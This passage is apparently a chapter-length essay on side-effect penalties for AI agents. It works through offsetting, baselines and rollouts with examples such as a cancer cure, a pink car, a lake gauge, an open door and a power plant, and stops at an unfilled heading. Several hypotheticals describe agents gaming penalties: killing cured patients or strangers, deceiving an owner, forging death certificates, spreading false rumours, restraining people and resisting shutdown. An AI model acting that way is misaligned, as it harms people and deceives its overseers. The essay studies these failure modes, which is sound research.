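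Gap in the total = |Σᵢ xᵢ − Σᵢ bᵢ|

Gap person by person = Σᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

| What the agent does | Deaths | Gap in the total | Gap person by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cures the patients and stops | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cures the patients, then kills 2,000 other people | 9,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Cures the patients, then kills the same patients | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |

Killing 2,000 other people closes the gap in the total, but the cured patients are still cured, and twice as many people now have a different fate than in the baseline. The agent has compensated for its effect by making an opposite change elsewhere. To reverse the effect, it would have to return the patients themselves to their baseline state, as in the last row. Opposite changes cancel only in the total, so the gap in the total can never be larger than the person-by-person gap, and a total that has returned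 to its baseline is no evidence that the agent has undone anything.

Suppose the cure earns 10,000 points and each unit of the gap subtracts one. If the gap is measured by the total, the agent gets 8,000 points for curing the patients and stopping, and 10,000 if it then kills other people. If the gap is measured person by person, killing other people leaves it with 6,000 points, so it has no reason to. But it gets 10,000 for killing the patients it has just cured. Yudkowsky's formula measures the gap person by person, which is why the victim in his example is the patient. The finer measure removes the incentive to compensate for the cure by killing other people, but not the incentive to reverse it by killing the patients, which is just as bad here.

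Yudkowsky also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. This applies to the total, which depends on how many people die but not on who they are, so the agent can choose whichever victims are easiest to reach.

However, Lindner and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Levinstein's advice against describing the world too finely, since an agent can then base its decisions on irrelevant differences. For instance, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop should work with broad aggregates instead of modelling every customer. Deaths should clearly be tracked person by person, but an average is good enough for the air in a room, because nobody cares where each molecule is. A designer can't tell from the penalty formula which kind of quantity they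 are dealing with.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to kill anyone afterwards, because its reference level is 7,000 deaths once the patients are cured. But the agent could build the offset into the cure. For example, it could give a drug that removes the tumour and then stops the patient's heart on the day the cancer would have killed her. If giving the drug is a single action, an inaction rollout predicts a death on that day whether or not the agent gives it, so the drug incurs a smaller penalty than an ordinary cure.

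It isn't obvious how to forbid this, because the effects of a single action don't separate neatly into the part that does the task and the part that cancels it. Penalizing each component of a plan separately would be too strict. An agent that built a self-driving car to take someone to work would lose points for each of the car's movements, even if the whole trip was harmless.

### The pink car

Suppose someone asks an agent to paint a blue car pink. The owner sees the car and posts about it online, which would not have happened if the agent had left the car alone. The post changes the contents of many computers and the beliefs of many people, and most of those changes are hard to reverse.

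If the agent is told to make the car pink while keeping the world as close as possible to the no-action world, it can't repaint the car blue without undoing the task. Most of what it can still restore is people's beliefs. In the no-action world, the owner believes the car is blue, so the agent is penalized if the owner learns that it is pink. The penalty depends on how much the owner's belief differs from that baseline, whether or not the belief is true. The agent can therefore lower its penalty by interfering with the owner's sight or tricking them in some other way.

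Yudkowsky lists this kind of behaviour, where the agent tries to make everything look as if it had done nothing, as a separate problem with the distance penalty. Lindner and colleagues say an offsetting agent "covers up its tracks", which is almost literally true in the pink car example.

Truncated relative reachability with no discounting left the vase safe because the agent could reverse the rescue, but it does not help with the car. Once the owner has told everyone about the car, a world in which nobody has heard of it may never again be reachable. The measure counts that as a loss, which the agent can avoid only by stopping the owner from finding out.

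Concealment also makes other mistakes harder to correct. An owner deceived about the paint can't complain that it is the wrong shade, or that the agent painted the windows too, so the agent's other side effects are likely to last longer.

### Moving the gauge

The agent can also alter the measuring instrument, leaving the world and people's beliefs alone. In the earlier lake example, the gauge read 88 cm when it would have read 92 cm without the agent. If the penalty is the difference between those readings, the agent can bring it to zero by pumping in 4 cm of water or by sliding the gauge until it reads 92 cm. Sliding the gauge is quicker and uses less energy, so any reward for speed or efficiency favours it.

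The death rate works the same way if the penalty uses official figures. The agent could restore the recorded rate by forging 2,000 death certificates, without killing anybody. This is far better than 2,000 murders, but health officials would conclude from the figures that the cure had failed. They might then withdraw it, and people would die of cancer as a result.

Designers can try to base the penalty on the agent's best estimate of the water level instead of the gauge reading. The agent then gains nothing by moving the gauge, provided it knows that it has moved the gauge and corrects its estimate. This change does not solve the pink car case, because the owner's belief is a real part of the world and the agent does restore it to its baseline value by deceiving the owner. If anything, a penalty based on an accurate model of everything would give the agent more such beliefs to restore.

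### Exempting the consequences of the task

A natural fix is to stop penalizing the agent for effects of the completed task. The agent would then have no reason to stop the death rate from falling after a cure, or to stop people from noticing that a car is pink. It would still be penalized for damage it causes while doing the task, such as spilling paint on the driveway.

But the exemption also covers disastrous effects. Suppose the agent paints the car with microscopic pink machines that copy themselves. The task is complete once the car is pink, but the machines go on to cover the street and everything beyond it. Their spread is exempt because it follows from the finished paint job, just as the owner's surprise does. A cancer cure that multiplied after it had worked and then consumed the biosphere would be exempt for the same reason.

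People can easily see that it is acceptable for an owner to notice a car but not for machines to consume the neighbourhood. But exempting acceptable consequences requires a definition of "acceptable", which would have to specify many of the human values that low impact was meant to avoid the need to specify.

Krakovna and colleagues would draw the distinction in the task reward, by rewarding results instead of actions, as they suggested for the vase. They concede that nobody can expect the reward to cover everything an agent should not do. But they think it is reasonable to ask a designer to specify what the agent should do, and that includes which effects belong to the task. For example, a designer could reward the agent for patients who are alive a year later.

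This seems workable for the cancer patients, whose survival is an obvious thing to reward. It is less convincing for the car, because few designers would think to reward the owner's knowledge of its colour. Lindner and colleagues raise two further difficulties. In many tasks there is no distinct finished state, and the agent earns reward in small amounts along the way. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has an incentive to prevent people from shutting it down. In the example, it would have reason to stay switched on for at least the year.

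### Consequences that most methods share

We may be able to draw the line without asking which consequences are good, by limiting the exemption to consequences that most ways of doing the task have in common. For example, nearly every way of painting a car pink, whether with a brush, a spray gun or a roller, leads to people noticing that it is pink, but very few lead to self-replicating machines.

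Suppose there are 100 ways to paint the car. The owner notices in 98 of them, and the paint replicates in one. If the exemption covers any effect that at least 90 of the methods produce, the agent is penalized for the replication but not for the owner noticing. The rule also handles the earlier cases correctly. Most cures for cancer lower the death rate, so a lower rate is exempt. Few cures involve killing strangers, and few paint jobs involve deceiving the owner, so the agent would be penalized for either.

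The result depends on how the agent counts methods. If there are 2,000 recipes for replicating paint and the agent treats each as a separate method, replication follows from 2,000 of 2,099 methods, or about 95 percent, and becomes exempt. The designer could count only methods that people use, which would exclude the machines. But that helps little with tasks nobody has ever done, such as curing every cancer, which are the tasks people would most want a very capable agent to do.

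Common consequences can also be harmful. If most ways of shutting down a damaged nuclear plant release some radiation, the release is exempt, and the agent has no incentive to look for an unusual method that releases none. The agent can also be penalized for a good consequence because it is rare. If a cancer drug happened to prevent strokes, which most cancer drugs don't do, the agent would be penalized for preventing them, and under the inaction baseline it would have a reason to cause other strokes to offset them.

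How often something happens is therefore only a rough guide to whether people want it. It might serve as a default for ordinary jobs, where people have already abandoned most of the harmful methods. I would trust it less as tasks get further from what people have done before.

### Nitrogen and what people know

Researchers discussing impact measures online have argued about whether an agent should ever undo its own side effects. In one example, an agent has to cool a data centre. Its plan would double the concentration of nitrogen in the atmosphere (an unrealistic figure, since air is already 78 percent nitrogen), but it could cheaply build machines to bring the level back to normal. The participant who offered this example thought the agent should build them, and that an impact measure discouraging this was flawed.

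Another participant objected that the agent shouldn't choose a plan that needs such a clean-up. If the machines break, or somebody switches the agent off before it has built them, the nitrogen stays. On this view, impact adds up over all the agent's actions, and a good final state doesn't make up for dangerous steps along the way. Otherwise, an agent could do almost anything and call it low impact if it tidied up at the end. The first participant agreed that the agent should avoid drastic plans, but said it should still clean up after carrying one out.

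I think both can be right, because they address different questions. We can reasonably want an agent to avoid plans that depend on a later repair, but to make the repair if it is already halfway through such a plan. The stepwise baseline gives the agent a reason to avoid the plan, but also a reason not to make the repair.

A third participant asked why the agent should restore nitrogen in particular. The agent's existence changes the brains of people who learn about it, and nobody wants it to restore those. But a designer who tells the agent to restore nitrogen and leave neurons alone has made a judgement about what matters. The participant agreed that the agent should restore the nitrogen, but doubted whether that instruction belongs in a measure of low impact, which was meant to avoid such judgements.

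This objection seems correct to me. Both changes are by-products of the agent's task, and a capable enough agent could undo either. But restoring the nitrogen gives people back the air they had, while restoring the neurons means erasing or falsifying what they know. The physical difference between a gas and a brain doesn't explain why the first helps people and the second harms them. Lindner and colleagues similarly conclude that the standard measures of deviation still need some notion of the value of an impact to avoid unsatisfactory behaviour.

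However, the judgement can be much shorter than a full account of human values. The rule "Never restore a quantity by deceiving or killing people" would rule out the worst behaviour in both the cancer case and the pink car case. But, as Yudkowsky says of penalties in general, if a designer blocks a system's best strategy, the new best strategy may be a similar one that the rule barely permits. An agent that may not lie to the owner might park the pink car where they will never see it, and an agent that may not kill might stop warning people about dangers until enough of them had died.

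Another option is to use the impact measure to decide what people should check. The agent lists the largest expected effects of its plan, and its operators approve the ones they want, such as a lower death rate. This moves the value judgements from the formula to the operators, who are better placed to make them. But it works only if the list is short enough to check. If ten operators can each make 40 quick checks a day, they can check 400 effects a day, and would miss a catastrophe ranked 1,000th. The agent might also learn to favour effects that its operators tend to approve by mistake.

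Some researchers would instead train the agent to predict which changes people would call a problem, using the size of a change as one clue among others. Critics reply that such a predictor could fail once the agent can do things that were absent from its training, including new ways of offsetting. For example, if a painting robot can't deceive anyone, its designers have no examples of deception to label.

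## The open door and the unfinished power plant: changes the agent should undo

An agent that cures a patient or rescues a vase should leave the result alone. But many of an agent's changes are only steps toward a result, and people usually want it to reverse those afterwards. A driver who speeds up on an empty stretch of road should still slow down for a red light. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used a door as an example.

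### A door, some wind and a vase

The agent starts inside a house and must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. The agent should close the door behind it, because it caused the danger to the vase and the task needs the door open only for a moment.

Closing the door is offsetting, because it cancels an effect of the agent's earlier action. In the conveyor-belt experiment, offsetting meant breaking the vase the agent had just saved, but here it protects a vase that the task doesn't mention.

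The simplest stepwise penalty does not penalize the agent for the broken vase. When the agent opens the door, the vase is still whole, as it would have been if the agent had stayed put, so there is no penalty. The vase breaks a step later, but it would also have broken if the agent had stood still in the doorway, so there is no penalty then either.

Measuring attainable utility doesn't necessarily help. Just after the door opens, the best way to pursue any goal that needs the vase is to close the door again, so the agent's ability to achieve such goals hardly falls. Once the agent walks away, it loses that ability, but it would also have lost it by standing still for that step.

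### How an inaction rollout works

Designers add inaction rollouts to make the agent pay for delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the simpler example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. Suppose the vase takes three steps to reach the ground. The penalty for dropping it comes from four operations:

1. Take the real state, with the vase in the air, and the stepwise baseline state, with the vase still safe at the top.
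2. From each state, use a model of the environment to predict what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. The vase breaks in one prediction and stays whole in the other.
3. Compare the two predictions step by step. The vase is whole in both until the third step, and broken in only one of them after that.
4. Combine the differences into a single penalty, which the agent pays immediately for dropping the vase.

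The model only has to predict what the world does while the agent is idle, which is easier than predicting the result of every possible action.

Researchers have handled the last operation differently. Turner and colleagues compared the two predictions at a single later step. If that is the second step, the vase is still falling and the agent pays nothing. If it is the tenth, the agent pays in full. Krakovna and colleagues counted every step instead, using the rollout value introduced with the conveyor belt. It can be written one step at a time:

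RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

Here I(s) is the state that follows s after one no-op. If nothing changes by itself, I(s) is the same as s, and the rollout value is V(s). Rollouts therefore matter only when the world keeps changing without the agent.

If a dropped vase breaks after n steps, and V is 1 until then and 0 afterward, dropping the vase lowers the rollout value by γⁿ. With γ at 0.99, the reduction is 0.97 for a three-step fall, 0.37 for damage after 100 steps, and less than 0.01 for damage after 500 steps. Counting every step avoids a sharp cut-off, but the agent still receives almost no penalty for harm that is slow enough.

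### Paying once for the open door

We can work through the door case with invented numbers. The agent loses 10 points if the wind breaks the vase, and the deviation measure counts nothing else. Closing the door takes an extra step and loses the agent 1 point. The inaction penalty applies once, when the agent reaches the shop. The table shows the total points lost under each plan.

| Baseline and deviation measure | Open the door and walk on | Open the door, then close it |
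|---|---|---|
| Stepwise without rollouts, truncated | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, truncated | 10 | 11 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, absolute | 10 | 21 |
| Inaction, truncated or absolute | 10 | 1 |

With rollouts, the stepwise agent loses 10 points when it opens the door, even if it is about to close it, because the rollout simulates the agent doing nothing afterwards. At the next step, the comparison starts from the open door. The vase will break if the agent walks away, but it would also break if the agent stood still, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door saves the vase but doesn't restore the 10 points.

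An absolute deviation measure makes this worse. Once the door is open, the baseline contains a broken vase. If the agent closes the door, the vase stays whole. The measure counts this as another deviation of 10, so it penalizes the agent once for endangering the vase and again for saving it.

The inaction baseline gives the right answer because it still compares the outcome with the closed house, where the vase is safe. The agent can avoid the whole penalty by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended measuring from the start of the episode, although their 2018 gridworld results had favoured the stepwise baseline.

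*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize doing nothing. These two properties are also why the agent leaves the door open.

### The red light

The same problem arises when an agent drives a car, but with a person at risk instead of a vase. The agent's task is to drive along a straight road from A to B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps rolling at a constant speed unless the agent acts. On the way, the agent comes to a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing the road. The agent should brake, wait and then accelerate again.

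Suppose reaching B earns 50 points, waiting at the light costs 1 point in lost time, and hitting the pedestrian carries a penalty of P. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent pays P as soon as it accelerates, because a car that nobody controls will run the light. It then has three options:

- If it never sets off, it gets 0.
- If it drives through the light, it gets 50 − P.
- If it brakes for the light, it gets 49 − P with a truncated measure and 49 − 2P with an absolute one.

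No value of P makes braking the best option. If P is 10, the agent runs the light, and if P is 1,000, it stays at A. Telling the agent that a dead pedestrian is far worse than a startled pigeon would be sensible advice about the deviation measure, but it would only make P larger, so the agent still wouldn't set off and then stop.

Under the inaction baseline, the car stays parked and the pedestrian crosses safely. An agent that drives through the light gets 50 − P, while one that brakes gets 49. It brakes whenever P is more than 1. (These figures leave out any penalty for moving the car to B, which is the same on both trips.)

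### Which effects belong to the task

Krakovna describes a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent has no reason to reverse its own work, but also no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion. The penalty can give it a reason to prevent that harm only by depending on what the agent does later, and then the agent also gains something by offsetting.

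Krakovna and colleagues distinguish wanted from unwanted offsetting by asking whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, and a broken vase is not part of the shopping task, so the agent should undo that effect. On the conveyor belt, keeping the vase whole is the objective, so the agent should leave that effect alone. Lindner and colleagues generalize this by separating states that are a means to completing the task from states that are consequences of completing it.

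None of the three standard baselines applies this test. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, while the inaction baseline allows both. The starting-state baseline would make the agent close the door and leave the rescued vase alone, but also take a diner's sushi.

*Low impact agency* considers a compromise that limits the comparison to a window of time. If the window is ten minutes, an agent that opens the door has a reason to close it within that time, but it incurs no penalty if the wind takes eleven minutes to reach the vase. The agent may also undo its own task within the window. The review suggests that this may not be too bad, since people want temporary effects undone. That reasoning is fair for a door, but less reassuring for a vase, which can break in a moment and stays broken after the window ends.

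### Two repairs

Krakovna's main fix combines the inaction baseline with her suggestion for the conveyor belt, which was to reward the result instead of the action. The agent then loses reward if it puts the rescued vase back on the belt, but not if it closes the front door, because it can still get to the shop.

Some tasks don't allow such a reward. For these, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns task reward. On the conveyor belt, the baseline restarts once the vase is off the belt. The vase would now stay whole if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to put it back. In the door case, the agent earns nothing until it reaches the shop, so the baseline remains the house with its door closed for the whole walk, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

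The restart works only if rewards are rare and mark completion of the task. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. If they rewarded the agent for stepping outside, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the agent would again have no reason to close it. The repair also needs an inaction rollout at each restart and at the end of the episode. Otherwise the agent could reach the shop before the wind reached the vase and receive no penalty for the damage.

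The inaction baseline also has a technical drawback because it depends on how long the agent has been running, whereas the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state. Standard reinforcement-learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the present state and action. Designers could restore that property by comparing the agent with one state drawn at random from the inaction rollout. They could also calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a prediction of the agent's whole course of action with a prediction of doing nothing, but that requires a model of everything the agent might do.

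### The power plant

The power-plant case tests these repairs on a larger task. An agent has to build a working nuclear power plant. It has finished most of the plant, which will soon start operating, but hasn't yet added the safety features. If the agent stops now, the plant will release dangerous radiation into the surrounding area, so the agent should add the safety features.

Suppose the leak carries a penalty of 100. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, an agent that makes the reactor operational first is penalized 100 as soon as it does so. Adding the safety features afterwards doesn't cancel this penalty, and under an absolute deviation measure it adds another 100. If the agent builds the safety features first, it gets no penalty for the leak. The total penalty for the same finished plant is therefore 0, 100 or 200, depending on the order of the work and the deviation measure.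 Under the inaction baseline, the agent gets no penalty for the leak in either order, provided it finishes before any radiation escapes.

All three objections that Lindner and colleagues made to rewarding results apply to the plant. A reward that prevents offsetting can also lead the agent to accept other damage. Suppose the agent loses 20 points a day while the plant exists. The reward for running it must then be more than 20 a day, or the agent would do better to dismantle it. If the reward is 30 a day and a leak subtracts 5, the agent gains 5 points a day from a leaking plant and loses 20 from an idle one. It therefore has a reason to start the plant before the safety features are ready.

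The task also has no finished state, because a power plant supplies electricity and produces reward continuously. Restarting the baseline at every reward would therefore restart it at every step, which brings back the stepwise baseline. An agent that earns reward for each day of operation also has a reason to resist engineers who want to switch it off.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph instead, a diagram of what causes what. The agent may not interfere with anything the goal state directly causes, but it may offset its other effects. In the door case, the open door leads both to the shop and to the broken vase. Being at the shop doesn't break the vase, so the agent may protect it. On the conveyor belt, taking the vase off the belt keeps it whole, so the agent must leave the vase alone.

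The power plant is harder for this proposal. If the goal is a running plant, the leak is a consequence of the goal, and the agent would have to leave it alone. Krakovna's test gives the right answer, because nobody builds a power plant to release radiation. A designer could define the goal as a plant that runs without leaking, but would then have to anticipate the leak and any other harm a running plant might cause. The proposal also requires a causal graph of the agent's environment, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the proposal to tasks without a goal state. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem.

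### Turner and Filan on cleaning up

Alexander Turner, who helped introduce the stepwise baseline, and AXRP host Daniel Filan disagreed about the power plant while discussing an early form of attainable utility. Filan thought it strange and dangerous that the penalty depended so heavily on whether the safety features came first or last. Turner thought this was a benefit because, as in the nitrogen example, somebody might switch the agent off before it finished. He thought a low-impact agent should keep each part of a plan low impact, as well as the whole.

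Filan replied that some good plans have unsafe beginnings, such as driving on a highway, where a driver who stops acting partway will crash. Turner answered that an impact measure can rule out the plan people have in mind, as long as it permits some safe way of reaching the goal. If none is available, designers can gradually raise the allowed impact until the agent finds a plan that works. Filan wanted a reason to believe that a safe alternative would exist whenever the original plan did.

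In the door case, the agent could fit a spring to the door before opening it, so that it closes by itself. The rollout from the open door then ends with the vase intact, and the agent loses only the time it spent fitting the spring. For the trip to B, the agent could build a car that drives itself and start it with a single action. The rollout would then include the car's own braking. But Filan pointed out that a successor that carries out the agent's plan in this way may be harder to interrupt. Switching off the agent would no longer stop the car, so the plan would lose some of the safety that Turner wanted from the stepwise baseline.

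Part of the disagreement is about how heavily to penalize the risk of interruption. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that somebody switches the agent off before it adds the safety features. The expected harm from the leak is then 5 points, but the stepwise baseline gives a penalty of 100, as if the interruption were certain. Under the inaction baseline, the agent counts the expected 5 points when it plans, which is more accurate if its 5 percent estimate is right. Turner's position is more persuasive when designers have little reason to trust that estimate.

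They also disagreed about accidents. If a robot's arm malfunctions and does damage, the damage becomes part of the stepwise baseline, and the robot has no reason to repair it. Filan preferred a baseline that would lead the robot to move the world back towards normal. Turner doubted that an agent should attempt repairs after its model of the world had failed to predict the damage. He would rather it did nothing while people shut it down and cleaned up.

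Filan agreed that the agent should do nothing once people are moving to shut it down, but thought they might take a while to notice the problem. He also expected many accidents to come from bad luck instead of a faulty model, and thought an agent with a good model might be in a good position to repair those. This seems right if one of a robot's arms malfunctions and another still works. Turner asked how an agent could decide what to offset without making value judgements, and Filan said he didn't know.

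### Plans the agent won't finish

Stuart Armstrong has argued that some baselines make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. The agent chooses a plan and then prefers to abandon it, even though it has learned nothing new.

In the door case, suppose the agent judges each plan as a whole by comparing its outcome with what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. While the agent is in the house, doing nothing keeps the vase safe. The penalty is 10 points for opening the door and walking on, but 1 point for opening and closing it, so the agent plans to close the door. In the doorway, it compares again. The vase will now break if the agent does nothing, so walking on has no penalty, while closing the door still has a penalty of 1 point, or 11 with an absolute measure, and the agent walks on. If it can foresee this while still in the house, it has a reason to commit itself in advance,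 for example by fitting the spring.

The inconsistency comes from moving the starting point of the comparison. If the inaction baseline stays fixed at the moment the agent began, closing the door is the better choice whether the agent is in the house or in the doorway. An agent that plans by adding up its stepwise penalties over the whole trip is also consistent, but it plans from the beginning to leave the door open.

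A proposal by Lindner and colleagues has the same problem. They object that an inaction rollout doesn't let the agent finish what it started. For example, a robot that jumps can't prepare for its landing, because the rollout assumes it does nothing in mid-air. They suggest predicting what the agent would do under its current policy instead. In the house, an agent that intends to close the door would then get no penalty for opening it, while one that intends to walk on would lose 10 points.

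This gives the agent a reason to choose the right policy, at least with a truncated measure. But once it is in the doorway, it has already avoided the 10 points, and closing the door still adds a penalty of 1. The proposal therefore works only if the agent can't change its policy halfway. It also gives up the protection Turner wanted. If somebody switches the agent off in the doorway, the door stays open, and the agent hasn't been penalized for the risk.

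### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually harmless for a cleaning robot, but not for a car on a highway, which needs continuous control. Lindner and colleagues point out that this is especially a problem for the stepwise baseline, which is based on what would happen if the agent let go of the controls at each moment of the journey. The inaction baseline is safe if the car starts out parked, but not if the agent takes over from a human driver on the highway.

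Suppose a crash counts as a deviation of 100, and the car is on a bend where it will crash unless the agent steers. Under the stepwise baseline, crashing brings no penalty, because the car would have crashed anyway. An absolute measure penalizes steering safely round the bend by 100 points, because the car ends up intact while the baseline car is wrecked. A truncated measure penalizes neither steering nor crashing, so only the task reward gives the agent a reason to stay on the road.

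Lindner and colleagues say that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues say that it should represent what happens by default, even when the default is bad, because its purpose is to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues' view suits the sushi case, where the agent shouldn't be held responsible for the meal. It is hard to defend in the highway case, because the agent is driving the car, and most people would say that it caused the crash if it let go of the wheel.

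A designer could replace the no-op with a better default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define in a way that doesn't depend on the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* requires only a designated baseline action, which leaves the choice to the designer. Braking gently might work on a quiet street but could be dangerous in fast traffic. Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts design a safe policy, though they warn that this takes time and isn't always possible. They think this problem has to be solved before designers can use impact penalties for tasks of this kind.

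Another option is to compare the agent with a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can hand control to a human at every step. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. Kosoy uses this baseline to judge performance, but a designer could try the same comparison in an impact penalty. The penalty would then compare the agent with a human driver on the highway, instead of an uncontrolled car, and with engineers at the power plant, who would presumably add the safety features. The agent would need to predict accurately what those people would do. It would also inherit their mistakes, so if nobody in the house ever remembers to close the front door, the agent would have no reason to close it either.

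## When people or other agents react to what the agent did

In the first lake example, the residents drew 5 cm of water whatever the agent did. Suppose instead that they see the agent draw its 4 cm and decide to draw only 3 cm. Evaporation still takes 3 cm, so the lake falls from 100 cm to 90 cm. If the agent had done nothing, the residents would have drawn their usual 5 cm and the lake would be at 92 cm.

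### Contributions that don't add up

Evaporation alone would have lowered the lake by 3 cm, the agent's direct effect by 4 cm and the residents' usual habits by 5 cm, for a total of 12 cm. The lake fell by only 10 cm because the agent prompted the residents to cut back, which kept the lake 2 cm higher. The agent's total effect was therefore to lower the lake by 2 cm.

An agent with the inaction baseline would pump in 2 cm. That restores the lake to its default level of 92 cm, but the residents still have 2 cm less water than they would have had. Pumping in 4 cm raises the lake to 94 cm. This is harmless if the residents then draw the 2 cm they gave up, because the lake returns to 92 cm and they have their full 5 cm. If they no longer want the water, the agent has raised the lake unnecessarily and may have flooded a jetty. The gauge reading is the same in either case, so the agent has to ask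 the residents or watch what they do.

A designer could also measure the residents' loss directly. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) added to an agent's reward an estimate of how well others in its environment could expect to do. Their gridworld agents ranged from self-centred to selfless, depending on the weight given to that estimate. At the lake, such an agent would take into account the missing 2 cm of water, but not the level itself. It would still need to know what the residents want, since a resident who was glad to stop watering the lawn has lost nothing.

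### Splitting an effect into parts

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, worked out how to separate the part of an action's effect that runs through other agents' behaviour from the part that runs through the state of the world. Their method needs worlds that never occurred, including one where the agent draws water but the residents behave as if it hadn't. For the lake, there are four levels to consider:

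| | Residents draw 3 cm | Residents draw 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent draws 4 cm | 90 cm (what happened) | 88 cm |
| Agent draws nothing | 94 cm | 92 cm (inaction baseline) |

If the agent had not drawn its water, the lake would be 2 cm higher, at 92 cm instead of 90 cm. Removing only the agent's draw would raise the level by 4 cm, to 94 cm. Changing only the residents' behaviour, to what it would have been without the draw, would lower the level by 2 cm, to 88 cm. These two effects add up to the total of 2 cm only because each change shifts the water level by the same amount whether or not the other is made.

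Suppose the measured quantity is whether boats can use a ramp, which needs a level of at least 93 cm. The ramp is unusable at 90 cm and would also have been unusable at 92 cm, so the agent's draw made no difference. Changing only the residents' behaviour makes no difference either. But changing only the agent's draw, while the residents' behaviour stays the same, raises the lake to 94 cm and opens the ramp. The two parts now add up to one open ramp, although the total effect is zero. An agent that relied on the second part would raise the lake to open a ramp that would have been closed without the agent.

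Triantafyllou and colleagues repaired the sum by measuring the second part in reverse, starting from the world where the agent did nothing:

Total effect = effect through other agents − reverse effect through the state

For the water level, this is (88 − 90) − (88 − 92) = 2 cm. The formula always works because the 88 cancels. For the ramp, every term is zero.

A large part of an action's effect can come from how people and other agents react to it. In a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, an AI system recommended treatments and a clinician could override them. For one patient whose treatment failed, Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated that a different decision by the clinician at step 10 would have given an 82 percent chance of success. They attributed about 46 percent of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards,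 and the rest to changes in the patient's condition.

The earlier paper *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of simulation to look for alternative actions that would very probably have saved a patient. At one fairly high level of trust in the AI, nearly 40 percent of the AI's alternative actions had most of their effect by changing what the clinician did. A recommendation can therefore look good because it leads the clinician to respond better, even if the treatment itself is no better.

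These figures depend on a model of how people would have reacted. Observations alone aren't enough to choose that model, because different causal models can fit the same data but predict different reactions. Triantafyllou and colleagues had to add an assumption about how chance affects each decision. When they deliberately made part of that assumption wrong in a test, their estimates could become much less accurate.

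### Clinginess

An agent is clingy if it restrains other people because it counts their actions as its own impact. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, a clingy agent took a diner's sushi to stop him from eating it. Using the inaction baseline prevented this, because the diner would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing. The baseline doesn't prevent clinginess when people react to the agent, since those reactions happen only because the agent acted.

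Turner asked when an agent can say that it didn't start a forest fire. The agent might light the fire, persuade somebody else to light it, accidentally provoke somebody into lighting it, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. In each case, there would have been no fire if the agent had done nothing. An agent that could foresee all these effects would have a reason to control what everyone else does.

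Suppose the lake's residents panic when they see the agent drawing water and take 7 cm instead of their usual 5. The level falls to 86 cm, which is 6 cm below the inaction baseline, so the agent loses 6 points at a penalty of 1 point per centimetre. It could reduce the loss to 4 points by hiding its draw or by locking the residents' pumps so that they take only 5 cm.

If the residents tend to cut back, the agent gains by making them cut back further. It could spread a false rumour that the water is contaminated, which might reduce their draw to 1 cm. The lake would then stand at exactly 92 cm and the penalty would disappear, but the residents would have lost 4 cm of water. The agent would have returned a total to its baseline by harming other people, as with the death rate after a cancer cure.

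Turner proposed instead comparing the actual outcome with one in which the agent does nothing and people still behave as though they had seen it act. If the residents draw 3 cm, the agent compares the actual 90 cm with 94 cm. If they draw 7 cm, it compares 86 cm with 90 cm. The gap is 4 cm either way, so the agent is held responsible only for the water it took and has no reason to restrain the residents.

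Longer plans need this comparison at every step, because some reactions are possible only after the agent has acted. If the agent pushes a vase within somebody's reach and that person breaks it, they couldn't have reacted that way if the vase had never moved. Turner also counted only effects that appear in the final outcome, so pushing a vase off a table and catching it doesn't count as breaking it.

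Under this proposal, an agent that wants the lake drained can persuade the residents to drain it, and their pumping won't count against the agent because it appears on both sides of the comparison. Turner concluded that there may be a fundamental trade-off. Holding an agent responsible for everything people do in response gives it a reason to restrain or manipulate them, but an agent responsible for none of it can get them to do the damage, so designers have to assume that people are incorruptible.

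A researcher who replied to Turner doubted the first half of this, arguing that freezing people in place is a large effect, so an agent held responsible for their reactions might just avoid influencing them. Turner said he didn't know how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without encouraging the agent to offset. In the lake example, the answer seems to depend on the deviation measure. A penalty on the water level alone wouldn't count the locked pumps, but a penalty on the residents' losses would, if those losses included their freedom to choose as well as their water.

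An agent should probably also allow some large reactions. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an agent cooking breakfast for Charlie, whose vote will decide an election. Charlie would normally eat apricots and vote for Alice, but would vote for Bob after eating biscuits. An agent held responsible for every reaction would serve apricots to avoid changing the result. Armstrong and Levinstein would have it serve biscuits, an ordinary breakfast that Charlie would enjoy more. Daniel Filan was less sure, because an agent allowed to tip many close decisions could gain a lot of influence over the world.

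### The supervisor and the sandwich

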